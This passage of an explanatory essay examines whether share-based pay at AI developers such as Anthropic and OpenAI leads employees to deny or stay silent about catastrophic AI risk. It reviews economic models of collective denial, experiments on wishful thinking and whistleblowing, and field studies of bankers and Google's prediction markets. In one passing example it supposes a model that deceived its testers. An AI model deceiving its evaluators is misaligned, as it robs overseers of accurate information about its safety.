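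Company shares make each employee's wealth depend more on what everyone else at the company does. Bénabou concludes that collective denial is more likely the more a group's members depend on its success and the fewer chances they have to get out. He expects it most in businesses with a new and complex technology, a good chance of large profits and a small chance of disaster. He was thinking of investment banks and the space shuttle, but the description fits AI developers at least as well.

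The model fits AI employees less well in another respect. Denial spreads in it because members bear the losses from one another's mistakes. If an AI system hurt only strangers and the company's shares kept their value, a colleague's denial would not worsen an employee's own prospects, so she would have no extra reason to join in. She could still stay silent for the money, but she would be knowingly withholding a concern.

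Being able to sell their shares should also weaken the effect on staff. There should therefore be more denial at OpenAI, whose staff must wait for the company to arrange a sale, than at Anthropic once its lock-up has ended. But Bénabou notes that employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension money in its shares. They could have moved it at nearly any time, and most never did.

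Leaders matter more than colleagues in a version of the model with managers and workers. Workers suffer badly if their manager misjudges the danger, but the manager suffers little if a worker does, so workers tend to adopt the manager's realism or denial. This could have mixed effects at AI companies. Amodei and Altman speak openly about catastrophe, which should make their staff readier to face it. But Amodei has also written that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Staff who take their beliefs from him would accept the danger but reject a halt or pause, which is one of the main things a public warning might achieve.

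In Bénabou's model, a group in denial also has a reason to treat a dissenter badly. Once people have committed to the project, bad news no longer helps them decide anything and only spoils their hopes, so they may refuse to listen or make an effort to silence the person who brought it. He calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the Trojan prophet whom nobody believed. Such treatment would add to C for someone like Lena, and it could happen even if nobody thought her warning would affect the share price.

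The same reasoning supports protecting whistleblowers before anyone has something to report. If staff expect bad news to come out anyway, they gain less from ignoring it. Bénabou shows that when denial is contagious, a group's members would be better off on average if they agreed on such protection at the start, even though they might all want to silence the whistleblower later.

The argument is theoretical, and Bénabou said that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. It would also be hard to test on AI companies because the same pay could go with either frankness or denial, so neither outspokenness nor silence among a company's rich employees would refute it.

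### Who joins and who stays

Paying staff largely in shares could make a workforce less worried without changing anyone's mind, because the offer appeals most to optimists. A candidate who thinks that governments will soon have to stop AI development, or that it will end in disaster, should value the shares much less than one who expects the company to flourish. Bénabou mentions earlier work by the economist Eric Van den Steen, in which managers with a strong vision tend to attract employees who already share it.

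AI companies seem aware that money affects who applies. According to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026), Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, and Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before the mission. The question might screen out people who want only the money, but not optimists, who can sincerely answer that they would stay because they expect the work to turn out well.

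Departures could have a similar effect. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried, and that each year 20% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others leave. After two years, about 19 worried researchers and 63 others remain, so the proportion who are worried has dropped from 30% to 23%. An outsider who compared the staff at the start and end of that period might conclude that the company had persuaded some of them to worry less.

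Unvested equity gives worried employees a reason to stay. Anthropic's low turnover may partly reflect worried employees who would otherwise have left. They could be useful there if they argue with their managers, and The Irish Times found that some staff at the leading companies were urging their executives to pause. The claim about shares concerns worried employees who stay for the money and say nothing, and they are harder to detect.

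### Why an owner might speak up

Shares can also give an employee a reason to raise the alarm, because she would lose her stake if a disaster destroyed the company. Suppose a slowdown would cost 10% of the company's value and a disaster would cost all of it. Shareholders as a whole would then gain from the slowdown if it cut the chance of disaster by more than ten percentage points. A cut of 15 points would leave them 5% better off on average.

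This argument is much stronger for founders than for their staff. A founder with $19.5 billion in shares who ordered that slowdown would gain nearly $1 billion in expectation. Lena's warning has only a 5% chance of causing it, so her expected gain is $50,000, and she would still risk forfeiting $10 million. KTVU reported that after Anthropic's listing, Amodei delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve safety. This is consistent with the argument, though he may have done it because he thought it was right rather than to protect the company's value. Unlike an employee, he did not have to risk being dismissed by his boss.

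Even for a founder, the argument holds only if the disaster would hurt the company, would happen while he still owned the shares, and would not happen anyway at a rival. Damage to outsiders costs shareholders nothing unless courts, regulators or customers make the company pay. Timing could also weaken the argument. The Korea Times quoted Coxon as saying that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". An employee who expects that, and plans to sell most of her shares by 2028, has little financial reason to prevent it. Long vesting periods and lock-ups make her hold shares for longer, so she has more reason to care about a distant accident but also more to forfeit if she warns of one.

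Money an employee has already made from selling shares could free her to speak. She no longer needs her salary, and she can pay a lawyer. She may also be willing to give up more to do what she thinks is right, so B rises. In Lena's case, B would have to rise by only a little over $100,000 for her to speak at once. The effect should be strongest among long-serving staff who have sold many of their shares and have few left to vest, and among people who have left the company.

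But an employee can be rich and still stand to lose money if the share price falls. Mint notes that Anthropic's staff may eventually use their shares as collateral for loans. Someone who borrows against her shares to buy a house keeps her whole stake, and if the price falls she still owes the full loan. New grants can also replace the shares an employee has sold. Selling shares reduces the money she could lose by giving a warning, but it also reduces her financial reason to give one, because a disaster at the company would cost her less.

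Lena could have a selfish reason to stay silent even though a catastrophe that killed everyone would make her shares worthless, because she would bear the forfeiture alone while everyone would share the benefit of her warning. The warning has a 5% chance of improving the odds of survival by two percentage points, so on average it lowers the danger by 0.1 points. If she values her own life at $50 million, that reduction is worth $50,000 to her, a fortieth of what she expects to forfeit. Most of the $2 million value she places on speaking therefore has to come from caring about other people. Her own survival would be enough reason to speak only if she thought her warning was very likely to work, or if it cost her almost nothing.

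Fear of extinction might not even help her see clearly. In the example above from Bénabou's model, doubling the loss in the bad case from 5 to 10 ends the denial, because the loss from carrying on becomes too large. But he also shows that a group that was facing the facts can fall into denial when the news gets worse, if its members depend on one another closely enough or were very confident at the start. He counts global warming among the problems that people may prefer to deny because nobody can escape them and one person can do little about them. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, and that her own warning would change nothing, is in the same position, with or without shares.

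## Experiments on money, belief and willingness to report

Lena could talk herself out of a worry only if people tend to believe what benefits them financially. That is hard to test inside an AI company, because the employees with the largest stakes differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how early they joined. In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign who gains from which answer, give everyone the same information and compare what they come to believe. Other researchers have instead asked managers whether they would report a fraud at a company that paid them in shares or options.

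### Reading the evidence from one side

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues, participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately predicted what a judge would award and earned money for accuracy. Everyone read the same case material, but some learned their side before reading it and others afterwards. Among those who learned their side first, plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did. The gap was smaller among those who learned it afterwards. *Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997), a follow-up, reported that greater bias made the two sides less likely to settle.

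Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that the bias came from evaluating information selectively. But people about to argue a case may also read for the arguments they will need, then base their predictions on what they remember best. Either could happen at an AI company. A researcher who opens an internal report on a model's failures already knows she owns shares, and she may also have to defend the company's safety record to recruits or journalists.

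Uri Gneezy and colleagues found a similar effect of timing among paid advisers in *Bribing the Self* (2020). The advisers earned a commission if they recommended a particular investment. Those who heard about the commission before they looked at the investments gave more biased advice than those who heard about it afterwards. If timing matters this much, a risk evaluator might judge a new model most fairly by writing down her view before she knew what its release was worth to her, but few employees who hold shares are in that position.

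Professionals are also susceptible to bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five short cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. The auditors gained nothing from either answer, so the difference came from imagining whom they worked for.

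Both groups rejected the accounts most of the time, but they may have been warier than usual because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. According to Carnegie Mellon University, physicians show a similar bias when they judge conflict-of-interest policies meant to regulate their own behaviour. AI companies also write many of their own safety policies.

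Moore and colleagues then tested whether money made the bias worse. They recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a company, which a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a valuation that nobody else would see. It could not affect the sale, so they had no reason to distort it. An agent earned an extra $3 if this figure was within $3 million of the professors' valuation. On average, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

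The agents worked under three pay schemes. Some received a flat $9. Others earned 50 cents more for every million dollars the price moved in their client's favour, which resembles pay in shares. The rest could receive up to $10 afterwards, at their client's discretion. The scheme made no significant difference to the private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee favoured their client, though they had no financial reason to.

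This result counts against the proposal on LessWrong to pay risk evaluators in cash. An evaluator with a salary and no shares still works for the company and answers to its managers, and in this experiment that sort of relationship was enough to bias people. But only 56 participants were agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay scheme, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect of pay.

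A further experiment with another 112 people gives weak evidence that money has some additional effect. All the agents received a flat fee, and the private valuations of the two sides' agents were $5.2 million apart. The valuations of the buyers and sellers, whose earnings depended on the price, were $7.4 million apart. But the buyers and sellers had also done the negotiating, so money might not explain the difference.

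That experiment also varied how well the agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their client leaned towards the client's interest by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million. This fits the idea that outside evaluators judge more independently than staff do, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

### What paying for accuracy does

The $3 that Moore and colleagues offered for accuracy may have been too little to make anyone try harder. Mayraz varied the sum in *Wishful Thinking* (2011). He showed 145 Oxford students charts of wheat prices and asked them to predict the price on a later date. In half the sessions the students were "Farmers", who earned more if the price was high, and in the other half "Bakers", who earned more if it was low. The price could be anything from £4,000 to £16,000, and a student usually earned £12 more at the best price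 than at the worst. A good prediction earned a bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session.

Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did, a gap of just under 4% of the possible range (p = 0.0002). Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted sometimes reporting something other than their best guess. Including them reduced the gap to £390. The students had no case to argue, and the price of wheat did not reflect on their abilities, so this is better evidence than the lawsuit that money alone can shift a belief. The true gap may have been larger, because a cautious Farmer had a reason to predict a low price so that the bonus would offset some of her loss if the price fell. However, every student in a session had the same role, so anything peculiar to a few sessions could have affected the result.

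Mayraz used the different bonuses to compare two theories. One, by the economists Brunnermeier and Parker, resembles that of Bénabou and Tirole: people choose beliefs as if they were trading the pleasure of looking forward to money against the cost of being wrong. In Mayraz's own theory, wishes affect beliefs whatever it costs. Applied to this experiment, the theories give these formulas for how far a person's prediction is from what she would otherwise believe:

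Brunnermeier and Parker: bias = h·k·v / a

Mayraz: bias = m·k·v

Here k is how much she gains for each pound the price moves in her favour, v is how uncertain she is about the price (the variance of her beliefs), and a is the size of the accuracy bonus. The values of h and m differ between people and are higher for those who care more about anticipation or are more optimistic. In both theories the bias grows with her stake and her uncertainty, but paying for accuracy reduces it only in Brunnermeier and Parker's theory.

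The gap between Farmers and Bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus. By Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, it should have been about £150 with the £2 bonus and £60 with the £5 bonus, but it was £569 and £645. The increase may be due to chance, but Mayraz could reject the predicted fall (p = 0.014). His estimates are imprecise, however. A fall of as much as £170 between the £1 and the £5 sessions would be consistent with his standard errors, so a larger bonus might still cut the bias by half.

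Uncertainty had a clearer effect. The gap was £635 on the six charts that left students least sure of the price, compared with £269 on the other six. Students who were more confident in their predictions also seemed more biased, with a gap of £628 compared with £276 for less confident students, though this difference is only borderline significant. AI employees' forecasts of catastrophe are probably more open to this kind of bias than their judgements about whether a particular test took place.

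Extra pay may do little to correct people's bias because they do not notice it. In the valuation experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the later version with flat fees, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were.

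Money can also make people work harder, but Jan Engelmann and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), found that higher pay for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when extra effort could make the evidence clearer. Paying an AI company's testers for each failure they find should therefore work reasonably well, because they can run more tests. It would be much harder to pay someone for an accurate forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to pay or be paid if it came true.

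### When wishes do not change beliefs

Some experiments have found no bias. In Kai Barron's *Belief updating* (2021), participants received a series of signals about which of two situations they were in, one of which paid more. On average they gave good and bad news about the same weight, and their beliefs stayed close to what the rules of probability require. Bar-Hillel and Budescu argued in 1995 that many older experiments showed only that people bet more on outcomes they want, without thinking those outcomes more likely.

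Barron's result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to believe whatever pays. One possible explanation is that his participants' clear signals left little room for interpretation, whereas two people can honestly read the same price chart differently. Mayraz's finding that the bias shrinks on clearer charts supports this explanation. The evidence about catastrophic risk from AI is more like the chart than the signals, since it consists largely of arguments, analogies and a few worrying test results.

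Another explanation is that people protect their self-image more than their money. Earlier experiments found that participants favoured good news about their own intelligence or looks. Mayraz describes a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster in which people became more confident that a horse would win once they had bet on it. He notes that this could be because they wanted the money or because they wanted to have chosen well. An AI researcher who has spent years at a company would find it equally unpleasant to conclude that she had been building something dangerous whether or not she held shares. If self-image explains most of the bias, changing how the company pays people won't reduce it much.

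Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about losses but not about gains. Their participants had to identify patterns on a screen, and were worse at recognising those that meant they might receive an electric shock or lose money. The bias disappeared when the patterns meant they might gain money instead. Whether this applies to shares might depend on how an employee thinks of them. An employee who regards her unvested equity as a bonus she may get one day would see it as a gain, but one who has already planned to buy a house with it would see a fall in the price as a loss. The result also suggests that people may fail to recognise signs of a catastrophe because they dread it, whether or not they own shares.

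Owners may even overreact to bad news. *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas, 2021) compared how people learn about goods they own and goods they don't. Owners became more optimistic than non-owners after good news and more pessimistic after bad news, while non-owners responded roughly as the rules of probability require. In one test, good reviews of a charger doubled the gap between what people would pay for it and what they would sell it for, and bad reviews eliminated the gap (*People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own*, Chicago Booth Review).

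If employees treat their company's shares like the charger, they should react more strongly than outsiders to bad news about the company, which is the opposite of denial. But the news in these experiments was about the quality of what people owned. A report that a model had deceived its testers is bad news for the world, but it might raise the share price if customers conclude that the model is unusually capable. An owner who pays close attention to what affects her shares might react strongly to a missed sales target and hardly at all to that report.

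### Whether option holders would report a fraud

In the experiments on reporting, people read about a fraud and say what they would do. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, surveyed 211 people who had received options from an employer, most of them managers or executives. The participants read about a department manager who discovers that the division manager keeps recording ordinary expenses as assets, which overstates profits. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the division manager through an anonymous hotline.

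The researchers varied two things at random. The first quarter of the options vested either the next day or in four years. The shares traded at $30, and the options gave the right to buy them at either $20, which made each option worth $10 if used at once, or $40, which made using them pointless for the time being. The average answers were:

| Options | First quarter vests tomorrow | First quarter vests in four years |
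|---|---|---|
| Right to buy at $20 | 6.04 | 5.49 |
| Right to buy at $40 | 5.45 | 5.80 |

People with valuable options that were about to vest were the most willing to report, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply protected their money. Scheetz and colleagues explain this with a theory that people think concretely about close things and abstractly about distant ones. In their account, someone with a lot to lose soon sees clearly that the fraud is damaging the company, and someone with little at stake for years can consider what is right. People with a lot at stake in the distant future, or little at stake soon, get mixed signals and hesitate.

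The group averages fit the theory but differ very little. Vesting and the option price together account for 1.7% of the variation in people's answers. The paper reports the combined effect as significant (p = 0.034) on a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The theory also implied that the group with distant options and a $40 price would be clearly more willing to report than the groups with mixed signals, but that group was not. The paper is a draft marked as under substantial revision. Its safest result is that none of the four arrangements had a large effect on what people said they would do.

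Scheetz and colleagues also asked a comparison group of 216 salaried employees the same question. They averaged 5.85, against 5.69 for the option holders. The difference is not significant, and option holders are probably somewhere between slightly more willing to report and almost half a point less willing. Scheetz and colleagues treat this as evidence that options alone do not discourage reporting, contrary to earlier research on company records. But the comparison is weak, because 57% of the comparison group said they had held stock options at some time.

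Participants who agreed with statements such as "Having a lot of money is one of my goals in life" were more willing to report. Each extra point on this seven-point scale of self-interest went with about half a point more willingness. Scheetz and colleagues suggest that self-interested people want to stop a fraud before it destroys their jobs and their options. By the same argument, an owner might speak up to protect her stake. The correlation may also arise because some people tick high numbers on every question.

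Some participants could protect themselves more simply by selling their shares. Among the 93 whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would do so once they discovered the fraud, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as half. When asked, 85% said they realised this would be insider trading. They were evenly split on whether to sell before or after reporting, and people who meant to sell were no more or less likely to report. Most of Anthropic's staff couldn't sell this way, because the company's trading plans make them fix their sales in advance.

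### When managers can sell their shares

Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared managers who held restricted stock, which they could not yet sell, with managers who held unrestricted stock. The managers with unrestricted stock were less willing to blow the whistle. Rose and colleagues reason that a manager who can sell today may prefer to keep quiet and sell before the price falls. A manager who can't sell will probably still own the shares when the fraud comes out, so she has more reason to stop it early.

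This seems to conflict with Bénabou and Tirole's argument that people who can't sell are more tempted to ignore bad news. Both could be true, because a fraud that a manager has already discovered is hard to explain away. Being unable to sell might make people slower to notice a problem but readier to report it once they have. If so, an employee who knows her company skipped a test would be more likely to report it while her shares are locked up, and one with a vague worry would be more likely to dismiss it.

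In the options experiment, when the price was $40, people whose options vested in four years were slightly more willing to report than those whose options vested the next day, which fits Rose and colleagues' result. When the price was $20, the order reversed. An employee who expects to sell soon may want to stop the fraud before it grows, or may plan to sell first, and a single question about intentions can't distinguish these motives. When people can sell may matter somewhat, but the experiments found effects in opposite directions.

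The argument for restricted shares also assumes that the truth will come out while the manager still owns them. That is likely in an accounting fraud, which becomes harder to hide as it grows. Many of the dangers that worry AI staff could appear only after their shares vest, or might never cost the company anything. In those cases, restricted shares give an employee no financial reason to speak early, and she still loses money if speaking lowers the share price.

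### Offering money to people who report

If money can discourage reporting, it should also be able to encourage it. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) ran a laboratory experiment on reporting law-breaking that benefits a firm at the public's expense. Financial rewards made people significantly more likely to report, and did not much weaken other motives, such as wanting approval. The prospect of being judged by others raised reporting in some circumstances and lowered it in others.

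Small rewards may discourage people from reporting fraud, according to a scenario study that NC State (2015) described. Participants who were offered money for reporting from the start became more willing to report when the sum went up, but those who started without an offer did not. Taylor, one of the researchers, thinks the first offer made people treat reporting as an economic decision rather than a moral one, so a sum they considered too small could put them off. She advises companies to focus on protecting whistleblowers from retaliation.

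Shares might have the same effect. An employee who checks the value of her stake every morning may consider what a warning would cost her before she considers whether it would be right. The study didn't test this, since its participants had no shares to lose. If it is true, a modest reward for reporting risks could discourage reporting at a company whose staff hold millions in equity, because it would prompt them to compare the reward with what they could lose.

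### From the laboratory to an AI company

The most that a student in Mayraz's experiment could gain from a favourable price was £12. The mean stake at Anthropic, $44 million at the listing price, is almost three million times as large. Both theories that Mayraz compared predict a bias proportional to the stake. In sessions with half the usual stake, the gap was about half as large (£260 against £495), but too few students took part in those sessions for this to be strong evidence. The rule can't hold for sums like those at Anthropic, because it would imply a bias of more than £1 billion in predicting a price that cannot exceed £16,000. Larger stakes probably increase the bias, but they also give people a reason to examine the evidence more carefully, and experiments with small sums can't show which effect is larger.

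The students also finished within an hour, while an employee has years in which she could collect excuses or see enough test results to make them implausible. She has colleagues to argue with, whereas most participants made their judgements alone, so the experiments don't show whether denial spreads through a group as Bénabou expects. Chance decided who was a Farmer, but employees choose their employer. Some people join AI companies because they are worried about the technology, and they may be harder to sway.

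The biases in these experiments changed some answers but left many unchanged. Auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts 71% of the time. A similar bias at an AI company would probably not affect someone who was sure that a model was dangerous. It could affect people for whom the decision to report was close, such as Lena, who needed only a slightly higher chance of success to speak.

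The reporting experiments leave out most of what would keep Lena quiet. An anonymous hotline greatly reduces the risk of forfeiture, by far her largest cost. Scheetz and colleagues also asked about reporting to a person inside the company and to someone outside it, but analysed only the hotline answers. Their participants had proof of a fraud, while many AI staff have a forecast that able colleagues dispute. The participants' stake was also imaginary, and so probably easier to overlook than the shares Anthropic employees hold. At least 44 of the 211 participants at first gave the wrong answer when asked whether options were a large part of the manager's pay.

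An experiment with AI staff could give more direct evidence. Researchers could show them the same safety report on an unnamed model, telling half that their own company had built it and half that a rival had. Loyalty alone might make staff more lenient towards their own company. But if that leniency grew with the size of a person's unsold stake, among people with similar jobs and length of service, shares would be the more likely explanation.

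## Field studies of how ownership affects beliefs

Economists have also studied people whose situations resemble that of AI staff more closely than a laboratory participant's does, including bankers during the American housing boom and technology staff betting on their own company's projects. Their personal purchases and private bets sometimes show whether they kept quiet about dangers because they sincerely saw their company or market too favourably, or because they were withholding what they knew. Their public statements can't show this, because they would say the same reassuring things in either case.

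### Bankers and their own homes

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks helped drive the boom by securitising mortgages, which means pooling home loans and selling investors a claim on the repayments. Many people later suspected that the bankers who packaged the loans had seen the crash coming and said nothing because the business paid so well.

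Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this suspicion in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the homes that such bankers bought and sold for themselves. A banker may praise mortgage investments at work to protect his bonus, but his bonus doesn't depend on whether he buys a holiday home, and he bears the loss himself if prices collapse. If he expected a crash, he would sell a spare home, or at least not buy one, whatever he told his clients. Cheng and colleagues considered homes a better guide to beliefs than a banker's trades in his own company's shares, because loyalty also affects those trades.

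The researchers took names from the public list of people registered for the securitisation industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and searched property records until they had data on 400 people. These were mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, who priced, bought or sold securitised mortgages. The researchers deliberately included many people from firms at the centre of the financial crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and AIG.

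Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with 400 equity analysts and 400 lawyers. The analysts covered large listed companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms and their pay also rose during the boom, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages. The lawyers did not practise real estate law and matched the managers in age and place of work, so they served as a sample of well-paid people in general.

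| | Securitisation managers | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold without replacement, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Second homes or more expensive homes bought, per 100 homeowners a year, 2004–2006 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Median price of a home bought in 2004–2006, as a multiple of income | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Gain or loss from trading homes, compared with never trading after early 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

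If the managers had known that house prices would fall, they should have sold more homes than the other groups or bought fewer, and they did neither. In 2005, after adjusting for age and for owning several homes, they bought about seven more second homes or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners than the analysts did. The differences from the analysts in 2004 and 2006, and all the differences from the lawyers, were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that the managers were not cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that they were unusually keen to buy.

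The managers were no more careful in Southern California, where the danger was greatest. Prices in Los Angeles rose by over 170% and then fell by over 40%, a much larger swing than in New York. In 2004 and 2005, managers who owned homes in Southern California bought second homes or more expensive ones more often than analysts there did. The difference was 22 purchases a year per 100 homeowners, compared with between five and six in New York. However, the Californian comparison includes only 52 people.

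Over the decade, the 161 managers who worked on the selling side of mortgage securities did six percentage points worse with their own homes than the 239 who worked for investors. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did nearly seven points worse than those at the firms that came through it best. These results fit sincere misjudgement much better than the suspicion that sellers were hiding what they knew.

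### Objections to reading beliefs from houses

A newly rich banker might buy a second home because he wants one, even if he expects it to lose value. The managers' average income when they bought a home rose by 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that someone who expected the good years to end would spend cautiously relative to his current income, but the managers' typical purchase stayed at about three times their income. In 2007 and 2008, the managers also sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, especially if they had lost their jobs, which suggests that they had expected their pay to last. The income figures come from mortgage applications, which probably understate bankers' pay and exist for only some of the buyers.

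The managers may also have bet against housing in some other way, since the property records don't show the rest of their savings, but this would have been difficult. Attempts to create a market for insuring against falling house prices had attracted almost no trade, and betting against homebuilders' shares is expensive and gives only rough protection. The managers didn't shift the risk to their lenders either. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price throughout the period, and they showed no preference for states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets.

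A more serious objection is that the managers were not subprime borrowers, the people with poor credit whose loans went bad first. Emails disclosed in lawsuits show that some issuers of the securities privately called them garbage. A banker could know that one pool of loans was bad, sell it anyway, and still believe that house prices in his own neighbourhood would hold. His house purchases would reflect his belief about prices, but they wouldn't show that he had kept quiet about the loans. Similarly, an AI employee might say nothing about one model's weak safeguards while sincerely thinking that the industry will avoid catastrophe. A study like this one would record her as having no concern.

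Financial incentives could still have caused the managers' sincere misjudgement. Cheng and colleagues note that badly designed incentives can distort what people believe, and that their tests can't show why the managers failed to foresee the crash. Bénabou and Tirole's theory would predict this result, since people whose income depended on rising prices had a reason to believe prices would keep rising. Another possible explanation is that nobody could have foreseen the crash by reasoning well from what was known in 2005, but in an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported evidence against this. Real estate lawyers, who knew the property market but did not work in securitisation, did better with their own homes than the managers did.

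The study also does not compare managers with large and small stakes in their firms. The analysts it uses for comparison worked in the same industry and presumably had similar pay packages, so it can't separate the effect of owning shares from the effect of working in the mortgage business. Cheng and colleagues doubted that changing bankers' contracts, for example by paying them more in restricted stock, would prevent the next crisis if the bankers' workplaces encouraged groupthink.

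### Bets inside Google, Ford and a third company

Some companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays one unit and trades at 0.3 implies that traders put the chance at about 30%. Companies can use these markets to learn what staff expect without asking anyone to deliver bad news to a manager.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a privately owned conglomerate. The published version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), calls Koch "Firm X". Cowgill had helped set up Google's markets while he worked there. The bets were accurate on the whole, and they beat the experts' forecasts at all three companies.

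Between 2005 and 2007, about 1,500 Google employees bet an artificial currency in the company's prediction markets, mostly on whether Google would reach its quarterly goals. They could win prizes worth $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found that the traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by ten percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, the one better for Google traded at an average of 46% and happened about 20% of the time.

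The optimism was strongest about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project and their friends were more likely than others to bet on its success, and new employees were more optimistic than established ones. Most new recruits had come straight from university and may not have realised that Google treated its deadlines as ambitious targets that teams should meet about 65% of the time. Experienced programmers at the headquarters bet against the optimists and made a profit.

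Some of this optimism may have been for show, because Google displayed the prices on its internal home page, where managers could see them, and a team could make its own project look healthier by betting on it. But strategy doesn't seem to explain why new recruits were optimistic or why optimism was related to the share price. The day after Google's shares rose by 2%, traders priced good outcomes three to four points higher than usual, and the effect disappeared within another day. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to mood. If employees had become more optimistic because they were richer, the effect should have lasted as long as the gain did.

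This is limited evidence against a simple link between the value of a person's stake and her optimism. A comparison of one day with the next would miss any constant effect of owning shares, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz did not compare employees with large and small stakes. The pattern across topics is stronger evidence. Demand for Google's products presumably matters more to its share price than whether one project meets its deadline, yet the bets on demand showed no significant optimism. Pride in one's own work, or inexperience, explains that better than money does. But Google left out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, so the markets did not cover the subjects on which owning shares would have had the most influence.

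The results from the other two companies also suggest that people are most optimistic about their own work. Koch's 57 traders bet almost entirely on outside events such as commodity prices and inflation, and showed no general optimism. Google's traders were not optimistic about outside events either. Ford staff overestimated how much focus groups would like possible new car features, but betting on a good outcome there always meant buying a contract, so the error may reflect a preference for buying over selling rather than optimism. That market also yielded only about two weeks of usable data.

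The optimism in Google's internal prediction markets shrank over time and had essentially disappeared by the end of the third quarter of 2007. Successful traders bet more, unsuccessful ones dropped out, and everyone saw the results every few months. An employee who forecasts a catastrophe from AI has no similar process to correct the forecast.

The Google data also bear on Bénabou's argument that denial spreads between colleagues. Cowgill and colleagues found that people who shared an office made the most similar bets. The similarity weakened with distance along the same floor, and the bets of people on different floors were no more alike than those of people in different cities. Google moved its American staff to new offices about every 90 days, so the researchers could check that like-minded people weren't choosing to sit together. Opinions therefore spread between neighbours, but accurate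 opinions could spread this way as easily as comfortable ones.

Bets also brought out doubts that staff might otherwise have kept to themselves. Google once failed for six consecutive quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and the market odds of meeting the goal were very low. At a company meeting, an executive joked that he was outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing at this company". Managers changed their plans and filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four other companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects later became a notorious failure.

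### Optimists and share options

Optimism can also lead to share pay, rather than result from it. If staff overvalue their company's shares, the company might save money by paying them in shares. Suppose Ruth thinks a $100 share is worth $150. She might accept one in place of $150 of salary, which would save her employer $50. But Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee sentiment and stock option compensation*, point out that if the shares trade on an exchange, Ruth can buy one herself for $100. She has no reason to give up more salary than that, so her optimism alone doesn't mean the company saves money by paying her in shares.

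The company can still profit if staff prefer its options to anything they could buy on the market, or if the market overprices the shares. In a 2005 version of the paper, Bergman and Jenter reported that firms grant options to staff at all levels when they are likely to be too optimistic about the company's shares, and when they are likely to prefer options to shares.

If employees at a company with generous equity are optimistic, that doesn't show that the equity made them so. The company might have chosen this form of pay because its staff were already optimistic. The limit that Bergman and Jenter describe is weaker at an unlisted company. A researcher at OpenAI can't easily buy its shares on the open market, so an optimist there may be willing to give up more salary for equity than at a listed company. At Anthropic the limit has applied since the November listing, at least for new grants.

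### Israeli voters with shares

None of these studies assigned ownership at random. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, did so in a trial before Israel's 2015 election. They gave likely voters either Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, including company shares in both cases, and paid them to trade actively for up to seven weeks. The voters received financial information but no political messages. Jha and Shayo also randomized how much each person started with and when they had to sell.

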